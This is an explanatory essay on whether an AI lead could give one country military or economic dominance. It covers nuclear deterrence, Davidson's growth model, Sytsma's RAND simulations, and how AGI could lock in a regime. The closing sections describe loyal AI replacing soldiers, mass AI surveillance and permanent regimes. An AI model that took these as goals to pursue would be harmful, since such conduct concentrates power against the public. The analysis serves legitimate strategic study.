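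Shooting down a missile usually costs more than firing one. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a defender who tries to keep up spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States studied this idea in the 1980s as Brilliant Pebbles and abandoned it because of its cost.

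However, going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one. At his prices, a tenfold reduction would make interceptors as expensive as missiles. The rival could then regain the advantage with decoys, which cost much less than either. The prices are only illustrative, but they show that the leader may need far larger savings than he forecasts.

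A near-perfect defence against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. Fearon also suggests that a threatened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory, noting that governments have never managed to keep out drugs. AI could perhaps detect the smuggling too, but the argument for dominance would then depend on AI solving several quite different problems almost perfectly.

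### Attacks on command systems

Nuclear weapons are useless to a government that cannot order their launch. The United States has more than 150 systems that warn of attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten this network, and the hardest to assess. Tests of Mythos showed that AI is already good at finding software flaws. Pimpale nonetheless thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely, and expects AI to help an attacker more by delaying or confusing their warnings.

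Defenders can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, keep several independent backups and bury command posts. Some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, because the other side might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war.

Stopping a government from giving orders would not necessarily prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister. They open it if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may order them to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that was meant to trigger retaliation if the leadership was dead. A successful cyberattack would therefore mainly delay retaliation, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons in that time.

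### How certain an attacker would have to be

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 percent chance against each submarine. Winter-Levy says a single submarine, such as one that survives, could carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances may not be independent, since one unexpected decoy or jammer could save the whole fleet.

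An attacker would have to estimate these odds without having tried the attack. Fearon thinks this is the main reason AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work together the first time, and a more capable AI could not make up for missing information. Geist goes further, arguing that some parts of the problem are impossible for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but he and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country on an AI system's assessment that it had located every Chinese weapon.

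People disagree about whether an attack must be perfect to be useful. According to what Winter-Levy describes as the dominant academic view, destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long included damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI cut the expected losses that much, American threats might become more credible even without a splendid first strike. That could give the leading country more bargaining power, though not nearly enough to dominate the world.

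Pimpale also thinks moral restraint against a disarming strike could weaken, because accurate missiles can destroy silos with smaller warheads and little fallout. He estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He doubts that a lagging country could protect itself for long by building more weapons if the leader could counter each one more cheaply. The lagging country could try to sabotage the leader's AI programme early or negotiate limits, but the leader would have little reason to accept limits that mostly helped its rival.

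His argument is strongest if AI progress is very fast, the leader can build very quickly, and the rival reacts slowly. Lalwani agrees that very rapid progress could change her assessment. Otherwise the defender has a much easier task, since only a few of its weapons need to survive and the attacker has to find nearly all of them. The competition is still risky, because states could protect their arsenals by dispersing weapons or giving junior officers authority to launch them, and both measures make accidents more likely.

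### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made, and its main rival could not have retaliated in kind.

The American arsenal was small during the nuclear monopoly. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, it had 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In spring 1947 the United States probably had parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled. The 13 weapons of 1947 had a combined power of 0.26 megatons, or about 20 kilotons each, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb. They could have killed enormous numbers of people, but the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and army to a German invasion. Soviet troops could also have responded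 to an American attack by advancing into Western Europe.

The bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians dispute how much. It also gave Western Europe some protection while most American soldiers went home. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin in 1948, or rejecting the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

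Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. Dialogue Review describes serious discussion of building up the arsenal and then threatening a first strike. But Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not expect the public to tolerate such an attack and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. They also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953. The American arsenal more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, just as the monopoly was ending, and did not reach 841 weapons until 1952.

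A country can therefore have a four-year lead in a revolutionary weapon and still lack the numbers or the will to dominate. An AI leader would start from a worse position in one respect, because its main rivals can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. But copying software is much faster than producing plutonium, so an AI leader might exploit its lead sooner. AI might also offer ways to disable a rival that kill far fewer people, which would weaken the reluctance that restrained American leaders. And the behavior of one democracy, tired after a world war, is weak evidence of what a dictator would do with a similar advantage. A participant in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* observes that whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on the holder's values.

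### Whether gradual progress could be enough

Many people associate a decisive advantage with a sudden intelligence explosion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for instance, think slow progress would more likely leave several powers, because developers would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that gradual progress could be enough. He starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that scenario, he gives at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage if it chose to.

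He thinks the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world if it had appeared in 1910. He also notes that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He concludes from such cases that, at several points in the past 300 years, a 30-year lead would have let one country conquer everyone else. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage.

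Kokotajlo argues that a project could take the lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use published ideas and keep its own discoveries secret, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of all the others. He expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, and notes that the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues report that other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Rivals could also pool their research, though Kokotajlo thinks AI research would be harder to share than goods because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

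Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument, which had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. A fixed number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead when the rival progresses faster. If the rival speeds up tenfold, the leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead. A leader that gets most of its progress from published research is unlikely to have that many. Kokotajlo still considers a decisive advantage possible, particularly if one company does around 30 percent of the important research. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, even if a company could not.

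Epoch AI measured an average American lead over China of seven months up to 2025, which is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. But for that lead to equal 30 years of industrial-era progress, technology would have to advance about 50 times as fast as it did then, and the lead would have to stay at seven months while progress sped up.

His historical cases also leave out the main obstacle to domination, which is nuclear retaliation. The fleets of 1850 and the armies of 1910 could not destroy an invader's cities after losing the war, but North Korea can threaten to, even though it is decades behind the United States in most technologies. A 30-year lead may once have been enough to conquer the world, but against a nuclear power the leader would also need a way to prevent retaliation.

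## Whether a lead could yield economic dominance

Nuclear weapons make it hard to dominate a great power by force, but a country might dominate its rivals without fighting if its economy grew much larger than theirs. Tom Davidson argues for this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In the extreme case, one country would produce more than 99 percent of world output, and it could do so by investing and trading, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls his ideas speculative, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

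Economic size would not by itself give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival, as North Korea's survival shows. But a country with 99 times its rivals' output could afford far more of the sensors, drones and interceptors needed to disarm them.

### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

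Davidson expects AGI, combined with robots that can do physical work, to change this. A country can already use its output to build more factories, but it cannot manufacture more workers. With AGI and robots it could. More output would pay for more chips and robots, which would produce more output, and the growth rate would rise as the economy grew. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

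where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is ten times as large grows ten times as fast.

If k = 0.001 and two economies start at 30 and 20, they initially grow at 3 percent and 2 percent a year. After 30 years, the larger reaches 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300 and the smaller reaches 20/(1 − 0.6) = 50. After 33 years, they reach 3,000 and about 59. The larger economy's share of their combined output rises from 60 percent at the start to 86 percent after 30 years and 98 percent after 33.

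The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always about 17 years behind. That delay produces a small gap in size while growth is slow and a large one once growth is fast, just as a constant lead in months can become a much larger lead in what AI can do. In a similar example from Davidson, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If both economies later double every two years, the same 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

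The equation cannot hold forever, since it gives the larger economy infinite output after 33 years and four months. A shortage of materials or the end of technological progress would slow growth before then, and how far ahead the leader gets depends on when that happens. If growth in the example stopped at 300, the leader would at most be several times as large as its rival, and the rival would eventually catch up. Davidson's argument therefore holds only if growth becomes extremely fast before it levels off. He thinks factories and computing power could double within weeks at the limits of technology.

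### Trade and foreign suppliers

The equation describes countries that grow alone. Trading countries share machines, materials and ideas, so Davidson thinks the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow the rest of the world therefore first needs more than half of world output. It could then threaten to stop trading unless the deals kept it ahead.

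Davidson thinks a lead in AI could lift the United States above half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would rise from a quarter to about 73 percent. The same relative growth would raise China's share from 20 percent to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far short of half. It is also easier to multiply a tiny share by eight than to expand a quarter of the world economy into three-quarters.

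A coalition would start from a better position. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output, by Davidson's rounded figures. More allies would add a little to this majority, but the coalition would lose it without the European Union, which produces about 15 percent.

No country or likely coalition makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. Unequal losses could change that result. For example, a leader that produces 60 units while the rest of the world produces 40 would fall behind if its output dropped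 to a third, or 20 units, and the others' output dropped only to two-thirds, or about 27.

Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible. The leader would replace its foreign suppliers over time, so its output would keep growing, but more slowly. If economies were doubling every year or even every week, the leader might think dominance was worth a short period of slower growth.

### Copying and theft

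Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that technology spreads. Other countries can copy a leader's discoveries instead of making their own, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Foreign developers can also distil any model they can pay to use, and they can buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

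The leader's own companies would spread its technology too. AGI could supply almost unlimited thinking, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI systems to direct workers in, say, German factories to build advanced robots, which could then build more robots. If several American companies competed for this business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. Germany would also learn how to make the robots, and the American seller would have no reason to treat that as a loss. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own companies richer, and Chinese companies might then win those customers.

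Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI.

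Copying might also be too slow to help followers. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would speed up less than research would, and his argument also applies to products. If engineers take a year to copy a robot while the leader makes decades of progress, the copy will be obsolete by the time they finish it. But this assumes that people do the copying. A follower with AI only slightly worse than the leader's could copy much faster, and one that could rent the leader's own AI might copy almost as fast as the leader invents. Copying is therefore most likely to help followers keep up when several companies sell advanced AI around the world, and least likely when one company or government has a monopoly and refuses to sell.

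### Break-aways and unclaimed resources

If a coalition outgrew everyone else, some of its members could later do the same to the rest. Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who expected this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that the members might accept the risk, be held together by a shared ideology, or use AI to make promises they could not break. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. But no single country has half of world output today, and a coalition would have to rely on shared beliefs and promises.

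Davidson also discusses resources in space that nobody controls yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would dwarf every economy on the planet. Expanding into space would make the leader more dominant only if arriving first brought a big advantage, which Davidson considers plausible but unsettled. Otherwise, a country with 60 percent of world output might capture only 60 percent of the new resources. Even a proportional share could make a temporary lead last, because a country that briefly produced 90 percent of world output could take 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep them after others caught up in technology.

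Whether a lead in AI could yield economic dominance depends largely on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson considers a company that has $1 trillion worth of factories and robots and can expect a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that pace the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later came to find faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might already be far better than AGI when the nine months began. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

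### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson's main argument starts from a difference in economic size. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models how a head start in AI could itself produce such a difference. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance in any period that matters strategically. Such an advantage would not necessarily let the leader coerce anyone, and a large outside shock could still end it.

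The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is zero when the two sides are equal. When hardware is plentiful, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change according to

rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

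Here β is how much the leader improves its AI by using it more widely, and ρ is how much improving its AI increases that use. The two λs measure whether a gap tends to close or widen by itself. They are negative if copying and saturated markets help the follower catch up. A λₓ of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

Even when both λs are negative, the lead can widen. A technology gap of x can sustain a deployment gap of ρx/|λ_z|, the point at which new use by the leader just offsets the follower's catching up. That deployment gap adds βρx/|λ_z| a year to the technology gap through learning, while copying removes |λₓ|x. Learning wins, and the gap widens, if

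βρ > λₓλ_z.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The product of β and ρ (0.81) is far greater than the product of the λs (0.04), so the lead widens, even though copying is fast and AI is only as productive as a human worker. In another case, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. Learning from use is then too weak to offset copying (0.005 against 0.0625), and the two sides converge.

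Limited hardware can keep a gap from growing even when it meets this condition. In a third case, βρ is 0.08 and λₓλ_z is 0.0225, so the gap should widen, but the leader has too few chips and data centres to use its better AI as widely as it wants. The lead then grows only if the leader turns extra income into new hardware fast enough. If investment in other kinds of capital is quick, the condition becomes βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ), where μ measures how strongly extra income raises hardware investment and λₕ measures how quickly a hardware gap closes. The third case fails this test, with 0.01 on the left and 0.015 on the right. However, the same equations imply that the gap would take about 30 years to halve, so a lead can last for decades without being self-reinforcing.

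An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive λₓ, meaning that better AI directly helps the leader extend its technological lead, whether or not the rest of its economy uses the technology.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He also varied how fast investment in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, responded to higher productivity. He counted the runs in which the two sides converged and those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

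| Head start | Converge, fast capital | Converge, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the sides converge, but it makes an extreme gap more common. A leader that started with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach 100 times the follower's income in 20 years. In the runs that ended in neither convergence nor an extreme gap, the lead was widening, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, which few people would call dominance.

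Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent involved an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 runs reached it because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two did so solely through the loop between learning and deployment. Sytsma is right that dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible in his model, but it is rare.

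He also tested whether two policies could still help the follower once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced computing with limits on supply chains and infrastructure, to slow the leader's AI improvements and hardware growth. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and restrictions on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20. The figures in brackets are the average delay in years in runs where the gap still occurred.

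| Type of run | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3.0% (0.4) | 6.2% (0.9) | 11.5% (1.3) |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% (0.0) | 0.6% (0.0) | 0.8% (0.1) |
| No explosion | Full-stack denial | 30.1% (2.6) | 67.5% (4.9) | 92.8% (6.9) |
| No explosion | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% (0.4) | 14.5% (0.8) | 19.3% (1.3) |

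During an intelligence explosion, neither policy has much effect by this stage. Strong denial works in about a quarter of such runs if the follower starts early. Without an explosion, strong denial nearly always succeeds, but this result rests on only about 80 runs. The model also leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut the leader off from chips and supplies. In reality, the United States, the current leader, restricts chip exports to China, the follower.

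### Why the results are not probabilities

The shares of simulation runs that produced extreme dominance, 39 to 62 percent, depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters. He chose wide ranges to explore possibilities, so the shares are not estimates of how likely extreme dominance is. For example, he drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up five-eighths of that range, so about five-eighths of the runs assume that a technological lead reinforces itself.

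Reweighting the runs can roughly undo the effect of this choice. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a positive λₓ, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about 5 percent, reached one. Someone who gave a self-reinforcing lead (a positive λₓ) a 10 percent chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent, compared with 51 percent across all runs.

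The rest of the model is also open to doubt. The top of the range for λₓ comes from a scenario in which only the leader has automated AI research, which makes its software progress four times as fast. Sytsma assumed that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence about their size. Their product therefore averages 0.25, while λₓλ_z cannot exceed 0.108 when both λs are negative, so the ranges favour learning over copying whenever hardware is plentiful.

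The model leaves out trade in goods and services, alliances and loss of control over AI. In its main version, AGI can replace human workers in every task. The model also keeps the strength of copying constant. If a follower instead copied faster as it fell further behind, because it had more to copy, the gap might become large but then stop growing. The model is most useful for identifying what would have to be true for a lead to widen by itself.

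### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

Many economists doubt that AI will accelerate growth nearly as much as these arguments require. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers faster growth "distinctly possible" after 150 years of American growth at about 2 percent a year, but he expects "weak links", the tasks not yet automated, to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. If a product takes ten hours of work and AI learns to do nine of them instantly, output per worker rises tenfold, then stops rising until a machine can do the last hour too.

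Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to American economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and find that the productivity of machines has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing the same tasks. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and it explains about half of past growth, according to a Markus' Academy summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The remaining human tasks are weak links that still hold output back. If they limit output strongly, even an unlimited supply of software would make the country only about 2 percent richer, because software accounts for about 2 percent of American output.

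One set of growth forecasts varies greatly with the assumed speed of automation. In one scenario, cited in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks machines will take over the remaining human tasks sooner. Even 13 percent would matter a great deal if only one country achieved it. If a country grew at 13 percent a year for 20 years while its rival grew at 2 percent, the ratio of its economy to its rival's would increase nearly eightfold.

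Other forecasters expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. In that scenario, growth reaches 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). A leader that grew at 3.5 percent for 25 years while its rivals grew at 2.4 percent would gain about 30 percent on them, far from a 100-fold gap.

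The respondents disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how capable AI would become, so better AI models alone may not settle the argument. If Jones and the surveyed economists are right, a country could have a large lead in AI for many years before its economy pulled far ahead.

### How much bottlenecks could slow a leader

Bottlenecks might matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because AI agents can change software and quickly test whether it has improved. Economists use r for the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If r stays above 1 after AI has taken over all AI research, each improvement supplies enough extra research labour to make the next one come sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, based on past progress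 in three areas of AI. At those values, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. The productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start this process, but according to the paper, newer systems are probably approaching it.

The calculation assumes that r stays high and that nothing else slows progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several things that might, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments and training, or a need for human judgement about which ideas to pursue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI would have to become more efficient to run as well as more capable. With a fixed supply of chips, developers can run more AI researchers only if each one needs less computing, and a fixed number of researchers could not keep progress growing exponentially.

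An r above 1 would show that AI progress could accelerate in a country that had automated its research. It would not prove that a national lead reinforces itself, which is what a positive λₓ means in Sytsma's model. If a rival automated its own research soon afterwards, or could copy new methods almost at once, both countries might accelerate without the gap between them growing.

An explosion in software would also have to reach the physical economy. Sytsma estimates from industry schedules that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Even smartphones, which people adopted unusually quickly, took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. If Ding is right that widespread use matters more than invention, these delays give rivals time to catch up.

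But physical work would have to be extremely hard to automate to hold growth back forever. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), high automation costs can preserve human work while computing power is limited. If computing power grows without limit, human work is sure to remain only if some essential physical task would be infinitely expensive to automate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that a more recent model by Davidson and his co-authors allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads quickly enough. The dispute is thus largely about speed, which is what matters for a country trying to outgrow the world. A ten-year bottleneck would only delay explosive growth, but a country with a seven-month lead could easily lose it before the bottleneck ended.

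Finally, gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, may be a poor guide to the power a leader gains. When some goods become very cheap to make, they often account for a smaller share of spending, and industries that improve slowly, such as those that depend on human service, account for a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore distinguishes GDP from physical growth in factories, infrastructure and manufactured goods, which could be rapid even while GDP grew more slowly. A country with unremarkable GDP figures could still be building far more robots, ships and missiles than its rivals.

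## How temporary dominance could fix the long-run future

No country has stayed dominant forever. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. A country that came to dominate the world through AI might lose its position too. Its lead could shape the distant future only if AI removed the usual causes of decline or the country left behind something that survived its fall.

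### Influence, dominance, persistence and lock-in

A country has influence if it can change what others do, and dominance if it can get its way even when everyone else resists. An effect is persistent if it lasts for centuries, whether or not the country that caused it is still powerful. Lock-in is stronger than persistence. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a lock-in as an event in which the long-run outcome of some important feature of the world goes from very uncertain to much less uncertain.

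Aristotle has had lasting influence without dominating anyone, while Nazi Germany dominated much of Europe for only a few years. Lock-in could also happen with nobody in charge. Human extinction would be one example, and another would be settlers spreading so far across space that nobody could ever govern them all, which would permanently rule out a united civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues avoid defining lock-in as a state that nobody can change, because a dictator who could change the laws but never wants to would leave the future just as settled.

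### Why dominance used to fade

Outsiders have often ended regimes by invading, but they can also weaken them by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons, so a cure for ageing would not by itself make dictatorships last.

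New technologies can change a society's values too. Farming led people to live close together in large groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, regimes fall to coups and revolutions, often because soldiers or police join the rebels or refuse to stop them.

### How AI could make a regime last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would let a regime remove all these causes of change. The regime would first need to record what it wants to preserve. A written text is a poor record, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new moral problem. An AGI could learn the regime's goals in great detail, discuss difficult cases with its founders, and judge new situations long after the founders had died. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to asking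 the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

The regime would also have to protect the record from damage. The simplest method is to store several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. Errors are not independent if one event, such as a meteor strike, can destroy every copy, so the regime would keep copies on several continents. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

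Even with a perfect copy of an AI's original goals, a working AI can still change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version for important decisions and giving it only the information it needs. The regime could brief many copies in different ways and let them debate, to check that the answer does not depend on how someone presents the facts. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more. A very cautious regime could ban whole subjects, including philosophy, if they tended to change its AI's mind.

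The economist Robin Hanson is unconvinced, pointing out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that software and organisations can already last indefinitely, yet software decays and the values of firms, cities and nations change. His examples show that immortality is not enough to preserve values, but they do not refute Finnveden and colleagues, because no firm can restart its founders to inspect its current managers. The larger gap in their argument is that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AGI the intended goals. They think a dominant regime could solve an easier version of this problem, since it would need only human-level AI and could use slow, expensive safety methods while banning competing systems. A country with strong rivals could not work so slowly.

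Loyal AI would also protect the regime from its own people. It could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel, and watch everyone else. In 2022, renting computing power at least roughly comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. Using that much to watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be $0.7 trillion a year, less than 1 percent of world output. At past rates of decline, which range from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, a thousandfold drop would take between 12 and 39 years.

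Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. MacAskill adds that a regime able to design the next generation of people and AI systems might not need surveillance at all, because its subjects would sincerely support it.

The last requirement is that nobody outside the regime can overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. On that assumption, they are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it was willing to stop growing and inventing. They also think it more likely than not that stability for a trillion years is possible, unless aliens intervene. These are judgements about what is feasible, and are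 much less informative about whether anyone would do it.

The argument explains how a dominant country could stay dominant, but not how a country with a lead of a few months would become dominant. Nuclear retaliation and the spread of technology are serious obstacles to becoming dominant, but they might also help a country preserve its own regime. MacAskill notes that a government could use AI to lock in its rule at home, and that this could last if the country kept a secure share of world power. A nuclear arsenal that no rival can destroy would help secure that share. The result could be several permanent regimes with no global ruler.

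### Choices that could outlast the country that made them

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to lock-in. An event causes it if the event could easily have gone differently, if its consequences last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if they predictably make the future better or worse. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and he gives no calculation for it.

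A government could turn temporary control into lasting control by repeatedly extending it. Suppose it secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 95 percent chance of success, the government would have about a 60 percent chance of completing ten steps (0.95^10), which would keep it in power for more than 10,000 years. But each step covers twice as much time as the one before, so the government's tools for keeping power would have to keep improving for the odds to stay at 95 percent.

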